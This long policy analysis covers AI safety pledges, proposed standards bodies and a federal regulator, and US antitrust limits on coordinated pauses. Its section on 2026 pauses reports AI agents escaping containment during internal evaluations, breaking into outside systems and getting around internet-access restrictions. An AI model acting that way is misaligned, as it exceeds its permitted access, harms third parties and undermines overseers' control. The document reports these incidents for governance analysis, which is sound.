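President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Its signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, ten companies, and four civil society organisations, according to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office cited in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Some reports add Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on that list. Google, Meta and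 the US and Chinese governments had not signed, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted, although the US Treasury Secretary attended.

The developers among the signatories promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders test the models, and build in ways to interrupt them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes two further ideas that would help outsiders more than another set of company policies. Signatories would publish the non-sensitive results of safety tests in a standard format and collect them in one public repository, and governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University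 of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he did not object to the declaration's content but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

King Charles III hosted the launch of the most recent text, the Dumfries House Principles, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The ten principles came out of a September meeting at a Scottish country house and two months of confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" (WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*) and for humans to stay in control. They do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026).

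It isn't clear that anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that companies helped to draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. Royal sources treated attendance at the reception as a sign of support. An outsider who wanted to hold Google to the principles would first have to show that Google had adopted them. One principle is that "technical power confers no right to govern", but it doesn't give anyone else the right to govern the companies that hold that power.

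The principles also call for red lines against AI that helps to make biological weapons, copies itself without permission or attacks critical systems. Setting them would take an international agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to get one at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, which would return the decision to states.

Together, the pledges cover most of the industry, but unevenly. The table includes companies that joined a pledge after its launch.

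| Company | Forum member | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Nvidia | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
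| xAI | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no | no |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. The Seoul commitments have the widest coverage and the strongest promise, and the companies' performance on them is the easiest to check.

### What researchers found when they kept score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

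The Seoul commitments required companies to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit, so we can partly check compliance by counting. Twenty companies signed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve with published policies in its 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shortfall looks worse than it was because some of the other eight, such as Inflection, had stopped competing at the frontier by then. xAI produced a draft just in time for the summit and said it would revise it within three months, but took about six.

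In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the improvement would require no new ideas. Nearly all the frameworks omitted two details on which the Seoul promise of restraint depends: a numerical limit on tolerable risk and the level of capability at which the company would stop development.

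Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The delay seems contrary to the purpose of the promise, since the public could use the model for weeks before they could read about its risks. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for such documents, and nobody had the authority to rule on the complaint.

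The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a pause in frontier development, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, all received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The index covers many safety practices that no company promised, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke a pledge.

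### Where the scores mislead

All of these exercises rely heavily on what companies disclose. The eleven companies that scored zero for protecting weights may have had poor security, or they may have had good security and kept the details private so as not to help thieves. A company can also earn full marks for a policy that its engineers ignore. Wang and colleagues sensibly concluded that companies should publish how they meet each promise, in a form that others can verify.

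An average score can hide the most important failures. If the eight White House commitments counted equally, a company that got full marks on seven but scored zero on securing its model weights would still average 87.5%. Yet anyone who stole those weights would have the whole model, and the company's good record on labelling AI-generated pictures would not make up for that.

The scores are even less useful for judging whether the commitments caused companies to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety policies in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and would probably have kept them without it. Economists studying Responsible Care faced the same difficulty, but they could compare its members with thousands of chemical plants outside the programme. The summit's effect is easier to see in companies such as Amazon and Naver, which published their first frameworks after signing. Having a deadline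 in front of governments and competitors probably led them to publish sooner.

A company can score well on its promises and still be dangerous in ways the promises don't cover. The company that scored highest on the White House promises in 2025 was also the one whose systems broke into another company's computers in 2026. The break-in doesn't discredit the scores, because it happened during an internal evaluation and the promises mainly concerned testing and release.

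### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic made the best-known individual commitment to restraint. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

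The change reflects the same problem as the race with a fast outsider, where a lab that holds back alone loses customers. Anthropic could argue that an honest statement of what it will do is better than a promise it would have to break under pressure. But several developers near the frontier are usually within a few months of one another, so a pause that depends on a significant lead might not be possible when the danger is greatest.

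The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic defines those thresholds itself, and whether it has broken the promise depends on how it now defines them. If the joint pledge constrained its signatories at all, a change like this should have led to a formal challenge or at least a ruling, but the signatories had set up no procedure for either.

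### Who stopped the training in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped containment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers (Transformer, *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

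Both companies then held back some of their work:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
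- OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and use that involved giving them tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that it had shelved a model due for release in October.

The companies gave something up by pausing, which is better evidence of restraint than any signed commitment, but it is poor evidence of joint governance. OpenAI and Anthropic each acted after an incident of its own, and they stopped different activities for different lengths of time. Under a pacing agreement, one would expect a common trigger, or a developer with no incident slowing down because another had found a danger. The accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries principles cannot have caused the August pauses, because none of them existed yet. The Forum existed,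 but it had no power to order a pause.

Earlier joint work may have somewhat influenced the pauses indirectly. Years of writing frameworks gave both companies staff whose job was to notice when a model crossed a threshold, and the Forum's members had already agreed that a model's ability to act on its own was worth warning one another about. But embarrassment, legal exposure and fear of regulation would explain the pauses at least as well. Stopping a training process whose safeguards have just failed is also partly ordinary repair. Shelving a finished model is harder to explain as repair, since a competitor might sell something similar in the meantime.

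The companies do not present their pauses as a substitute for rules. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately cited the pauses while calling for tighter controls on advanced AI (Grande, 2026). OpenAI had said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, and nothing obliged its rivals to wait.

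## Could a sector standards body govern the developers?

A sector-wide standards body could decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, instead of leaving that to the developer. The body would write tests for frontier models, run them or approve others to run them, and hold every developer to the same pass mark. The best-known plan for such a body came from inside the industry.

### Hassabis's proposal

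Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a private standards body under federal supervision, much like FINRA, the regulator that American brokers fund. He published the plan on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5.

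Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to evade its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

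A model would count as a frontier model based on its benchmark results, not its developer's size, and all other models would be exempt. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually need secret tests of its own, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Industry would probably provide most of the money. Large-scale testing takes a lot of computing power, and the people who can do it are in demand at the companies whose models they would test.

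Press accounts usually describe a board with an independent majority, a detail that comes from an interview, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In his own text, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. An independent majority could change which releases are blocked, depending on the voting rule. On a board of nine, five independent members could block a release by themselves if five votes were enough, but they would need one of the other four if a block took six. "Independent" also needs a definition, since many leading AI researchers have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

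Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if necessary. It would then oversee a pacing agreement, but he doesn't explain what would trigger the slowdown, how long it could last or what would happen to a developer that refused.

TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, although xAI's Elon Musk called it only a good starting point. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. He gave up running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

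### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis had wanted the US government to back the body from the start. The draft order that would have created such a body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, according to reporting by The Information relayed in 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

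OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four jobs for it:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release;
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
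- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

Spelling out existing promises could be very useful, because the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own danger thresholds. Rules for incident reporting will probably be harder to write than they sound. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later a "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

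The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Another is Sriram Krishnan, until recently an AI adviser to Trump, who had told the *Financial Times* that there would be no "FDA for AI". The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises the US government's testing centre. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on the list, so it suggests what kind of person the companies want more than who will take office. Christiano's two positions show how hard it would be to find a qualified scientist with no ties to anyone involved.

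The government's testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already tests frontier models. Some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to do everything necessary, and some want tests beyond CAISI's. They have not settled who would do what. If the Authority and CAISI both test a model and disagree, somebody will have to decide which result counts.

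By early December 2026 the Authority still seemed to be only a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but neither the companies nor an established outlet appears to have confirmed it. On 3 December the White House and six companies agreed on deadlines, listed by CNA, for each company's own auditor and controls. None of the deadlines involves the Authority. The three companies had set a target of the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the plan was not yet late.

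### One model, from notice to penalty

Suppose that a developer called Larch wants to release a new model on 1 March 2027, and that the Authority has opened and adopted Hassabis's plan. The process might go like this:

1. Larch gives notice and hands over the model on 30 January. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so Larch could also wait until the last week of February. *No published rule on the minimum notice.*
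2. The Authority runs its benchmarks to see whether the model counts as a frontier model. *No published benchmarks or thresholds.*
3. Testers spend February trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *No published rule on how much help is too much, or on whether testers may switch off the safeguards.*
4. The model fails, because it gives a novice useful advice about a pathogen. While testing is voluntary, Larch can release it anyway. *No published rule on who learns of the failure.*
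5. Larch adds a filter and asks for another test. *No published rule on whether the 30 days start again.*
6. The model fails again, and Larch appeals on the ground that the same advice is in textbooks. *No published rule on who hears the appeal, or on whether the release must wait for it.*
7. Larch releases the model on 1 March without a pass. Under compulsory testing it would have no right to sell in the United States. *No published rule on fines or on who would enforce the ban.*
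8. In April a customer finds a way round the filter. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body on critical flaws found after release. *No published rule that would let the Authority order a withdrawal.*

Gaps like these are normal in a plan a few months old, and the founders may have private drafts that fill some of them. But developers' interests differ most over the rules that are still missing.

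Even deciding which models are frontier models is difficult. In November, OpenAI and Microsoft published measurements of their models' perplexity on the same day, and OpenAI's leaders proposed it as one ingredient of a shared yardstick, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, and the text has N words, then:

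perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model deceives its users or can break into a computer. Later training can also improve such skills without making the model better at predicting ordinary text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agrees that perplexity isn't enough alone.

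Testing capacity matters as much as the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI must test each model but cannot block its release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a system restrains developers only if the testers can keep up with submissions. If eight developers each submitted a model every three months, there would be 32 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, a body that could run two at a time would finish about 24, and a quarter of the models would reach the public without a complete test.

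Testing before release would not have caught every flaw in Fable 5 either. According to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon got round one of the model's safeguards after its launch. An agreed procedure for fixing such flaws might have prevented the worldwide shutdown, but the US government would still have had the power to order one.

### How closely does the plan resemble FINRA?

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
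|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by federal law | Not at first; later they would need a pass to sell in the US | Not decided |
| Who supervises it? | Securities and Exchange Commission | US government | No government body |
| Who sits on the board? | More outsiders than industry members | Independent experts, industry, government and open-source developers | Not decided |
| Who pays? | Mainly member firms | Mainly industry | No details |
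| What are the penalties? | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US sales, once tests are compulsory | No details |
| Who hears appeals? | FINRA, then the Commission, then the courts | No details | No details |

FINRA is powerful because a broker cannot leave it and stay in business. A developer that disliked the Authority's verdict could resign and lose only its reputation for cooperating. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the same point about the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee, which sets banking rules. He told TechCentral that both worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that without penalties the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

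FINRA also gets its money from thousands of firms. If three founding companies shared the Authority's costs equally, any one of them could remove a third of its budget by leaving, which would put pressure on the staff testing that company's next model. A levy fixed by law, or several years' funding paid in advance, would reduce this pressure.

The Authority's work would also differ from FINRA's. FINRA mostly checks how brokers behave and doesn't decide whether a particular share is safe to buy. The Authority would have to judge new products whose dangers nobody fully understands, which is closer to the work of a drug or aviation regulator. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. In July, the Council on Foreign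 Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still said that industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style body, and argued that its design would decide whether it worked. The founders have since gone ahead without the kind of federal supervisor that gives FINRA's decisions their force.

### The case for a federal agency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to have the final say. In a June essay, he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. A framework that Anthropic published the same month would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026). The four dangers it lists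 are biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development.

Amodei went further on 30 November with a plan that, according to Portfolio, would require developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks, with roughly the same access as employees. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability if the developer lacked adequate safeguards, even without evidence of an immediate threat. A developer would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop further capabilities.

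That waiting period covers a risk that Hassabis's test would miss. A developer could use a dangerous model to design its successor for months before giving the public or the standards body notice of a release. If the main fear is AI that improves itself with little human involvement, a test 30 days before release comes too late.

Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply, because a single company can wreck a voluntary scheme. His argument is convincing for problems where one company's refusal defeats the purpose, such as withholding a dangerous ability, but weaker for testing methods.

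Anthropic can consistently help found the Authority and ask for an agency, since an agency could use the Authority's tests. Suleyman thinks no regulator yet has the technical skill for the job. Under a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accredited private firms would check developers under government supervision, and the government could ask a court to halt a system if these checks failed to prevent a serious threat. Private experts would then do much of the technical work without having to enforce anything against their own clients. This seems better than either a private body with no power or an agency with no testers.

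David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Anthropic's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. He says a draft bill circulated by the company's lobbyists would apply to models trained with as little as one hundredth of the computing power needed for today's best models, and would count the computing power used in a model's original training when someone later adapts it. A start-up that adapted a large open model might therefore face audits, evaluators in its offices and the risk of a court order. Amodei replies that his rules would fall only or mainly on frontier companies. The June framework's minimums for revenue and research spending would exempt most start-ups. If the draft bill lacks those minimums, adding them would address much of Sacks's complaint.

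An agency would not stop the federal government from repeatedly changing course, and a president could appoint a head who declined to use the agency's powers. But an agency that had to follow published rules would have found it harder to do what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5 with a single letter.

### Who would be left out?

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. In a blog post that The Straits Times quotes, he wrote that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

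Gomez's complaint about a cartel is more about exclusion than about the price fixing or output limits that usually define one. It has some support, because the cost of review could take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If preparing a model for review costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 5% for one with $100 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but that protects a small company only until it builds a model good enough to compete with the founders. The founders would also have helped decide where the frontier begins.

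The same feature has an innocent explanation, since the most capable models are most worth testing. A body that served safety rather than its members' interests would let rivals see and challenge its rules. The Authority could voluntarily open its rule changes to public comment, as happens with FINRA's, lower its fees for small developers and give some votes to companies that didn't found it. Competition law may require some of these steps.

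Meta and Nvidia object to more than the membership. Huang called predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and said they had no basis in science. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so it would lose money in a slowdown, but that doesn't make Huang wrong. Both companies signed the White House accord, under which each company designs its own controls. They seem more willing to accept checks on their own rules than rules their competitors helped write.

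Developers who publish their models' weights have a particular reason to worry, because they might have to meet standards they had no part in writing. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the first round of tests, although the Authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. But testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights. Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber capabilities, along with worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in open models within 18 months.

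Chinese developers are the largest gap. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model from any country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel DeepSeek or Zhipu to take part. If a model's weights are public, the Authority could download and test it without the developer's cooperation, but only after its release. Congress could then forbid American cloud companies to host a model that failed, which would make it less convenient to use in the United States but wouldn't affect copies elsewhere.

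The leading developers disagree about what to do beyond that. Suleyman thinks an agreement with China is the only way forward. Amodei would tighten chip controls so that American companies gain a big enough lead to slow down safely. A standards body could not arrange either of these.

### What formal technical standards cover

Other organisations have written technical standards for decades. Two of the largest are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* explains that their joint standard ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for AI management systems and that ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risks. Eswatini's national standards authority is using both for a new centre that plans to test AI systems with African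 languages and data. Small countries can therefore already take part in this kind of work, which they could not automatically do in a body run by three American companies.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so an auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assessed them, kept records and corrected its mistakes. The standard does not set a level of danger at which the company must stop, so Larch could hold a certificate and still fail the pathogen test. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and a competitor willing to take much greater risks could obtain the same one if it managed them in an orderly way.

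The European Union gives standards more legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method meets the Act's requirements.

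The committees missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC let some drafts skip a final vote to save time, and a month later the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready. Such committees seek consensus among companies, national delegations and other interested groups, which makes the standards more legitimate but takes years. Hassabis's quarterly updates would be impossible under this procedure.

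The EU used a quicker method for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in under a year, with comments from hundreds of participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, whereas a company that stayed out of the Standards Authority would have no other rules to follow instead.

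### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The most direct way is for a legislature to write the standard into law. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would do this with its Australian AI Standards (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Frontier companies that want to operate in the country would have to secure their models, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government published its plan alongside the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. It has not yet set thresholds, penalties or a starting date.

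A law can also reward compliance without requiring it. The American congressman Sam Liccardo has proposed a bill that would let CAISI define the best safety practices for each kind of risk and identify the models that meet them. The developers of those models would be protected from liability under state law for that risk through preemption, in which national law displaces state law. A developer that ignored CAISI's standard could still be sued under state law. But the industry's best practice may not be good. It would have earned only 52% on Stelling and colleagues' scale for safety frameworks. People harmed by a model that met the standard could lose their right to sue under state law even though the developer's safeguards were mediocre.

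Contracts can do the same without a legislature. A bank might agree to buy access to Larch's model only if Larch keeps a certificate from the Authority and reports incidents within three days. If Larch loses the certificate, the bank can cancel and perhaps claim damages. In *United States*, a guide to the new American rules, Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties like these. One bank has little influence over a leading developer, but any developer would find it hard to refuse a clause that most large customers used.

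Governments can use their purchasing in the same way, by accepting bids only from developers that meet a standard. They can choose from several standards, and may soon have another. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The three founders could start with contracts and public purchasing, since neither requires legislation from Congress. But both work only for models offered to customers. If a developer keeps its most capable model in-house to build the next one, no customer can insist on a certificate, so at that stage the standard would need to be required by law or by a binding agreement among the developers.

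## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

A binding agreement among developers could cover the models they keep in-house, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a company that promises its chips to one buyer can't sell them to another. The Supreme Court has therefore long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

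Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements between two or more parties, so Anthropic would not break it by deciding on its own to delay a model that looks dangerous. But Anthropic and Google could break the law by promising each other that both will delay. The Justice Department can prosecute companies and their executives, who face up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and a court can make any one participant pay the whole sum.

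### How a court would judge a pause

Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without considering their effects or any justification for them. These include price fixing, bid rigging and "naked" limits on output, whose only purpose is to restrict what competitors produce. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument would be unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court classed as a naked restraint.

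Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually goes in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for instance through higher prices or worse products.
2. The defendants show that it also has benefits for competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefits.

The doctrine of ancillary restraints often decides which treatment an agreement gets. A restraint is ancillary if it is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. If two labs build a testing facility together and agree that neither will release a model while the facility is still testing it, the delay serves the joint testing. An agreement between the same labs simply to train nothing for six months would not be ancillary, because there would be no joint project for it to support.

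Lawyers disagree about how far this doctrine extends. The French technology site Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks it protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because they increase output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs made their own position harder by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols with slower releases as a by-product.

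Lawrence's argument has some force, since a bad enough accident could shut down much of the industry, as nuclear utilities feared after Three Mile Island. But the labs would have to prove it in court, and nobody has the evidence they would need about how likely a disaster is.

It is unclear whether a court would hold a pause illegal per se, without considering its justifications. A pause limits how quickly products improve rather than how many subscriptions a company can sell, and judges usually want experience with a type of agreement before they rule out any defence of it. Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have to contend with National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because competition would endanger public safety.

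### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that the ban protected the public, because if engineers competed on price, some would cut corners, and bridges and buildings might collapse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is unreasonable, which is a question only Congress can decide.

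The usual case for pacing looks uncomfortably similar. The labs say that none of them can slow down alone, because a rival would take its customers, so they need to slow down together. In effect, they are saying that competition causes the danger.

An agreement among AI labs might be easier to defend than the engineers' ban, which covered simple and complicated projects alike, whether or not anyone's life was at stake. The labs' agreement could apply only to models that had failed a particular test. The Court also left room for professional rules that regulate competition in a way that promotes it. A common test for dangerous abilities might qualify, because it would let customers compare products on safety. A general limit on the speed of research would be much harder to justify on that ground.

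### When a safety standard becomes a weapon

Companies have used safety standards to hurt rivals, which gives judges another reason to be wary of safety arguments. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned devices that shut off a boiler when the water runs low. An executive of the leading manufacturer sat on a committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices with a time delay, like the one made by a smaller firm, Hydrolevel. The committee's chairman then prepared a reply implying that such devices were unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it to put off Hydrolevel's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though the society had not approved the scheme.

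In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires learned that a fire-safety association was about to vote on allowing plastic tubing in its electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's voting rules, and many governments copied its code into law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as lobbying protected from antitrust law.

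Both cases matter for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If an employee of one founding company helped fail a competitor's open model on thin evidence, the competitor could sue the company and possibly the Authority. In *Allied Tube*, the Court explained that private standards are tolerable when they rest on expert judgement and procedures keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result. An independent panel would therefore protect the founding companies as well as their competitors.

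### Amodei's three steps, from low risk to high

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. He proposed three steps to slow development without halting it. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

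The second step covers a wide range of conduct. In Holland & Knight's example of a checkpoint, a developer whose model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate must obtain specified certifications before going further. Other limits could apply to computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. No court has ruled on any of these, so the ratings below are inferences from older cases.

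| What the developers do | Step | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods and known jailbreaks | Could support step 2 | Low |
| Each admit outside evaluators | 1 | Low |
| Agree on minimum safety standards | 2 | Moderate, mainly if the standards shut out rivals |
| Agree to stop at a checkpoint until a model passes its tests | 2 | High |
| Agree on a maximum size for training runs | 2 | Very high |
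| Obey limits that governments have made law | 3 | Low |

Serious legal risk begins when a developer gives up its freedom to decide what to train and when to release it. Developers that share a test for biological dangers still make those decisions themselves. A checkpoint restricts that freedom, but only for models that have shown a specific danger, so the labs could at least argue that the restriction is no wider than necessary. A limit on training runs would restrict safe models as well as dangerous ones.

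Even the low-risk activities need some care. An evaluator working inside several labs could become a channel for collusion if it told one lab when another planned to launch. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Limited access makes evaluators less useful, but it also reduces the risk of such leaks.

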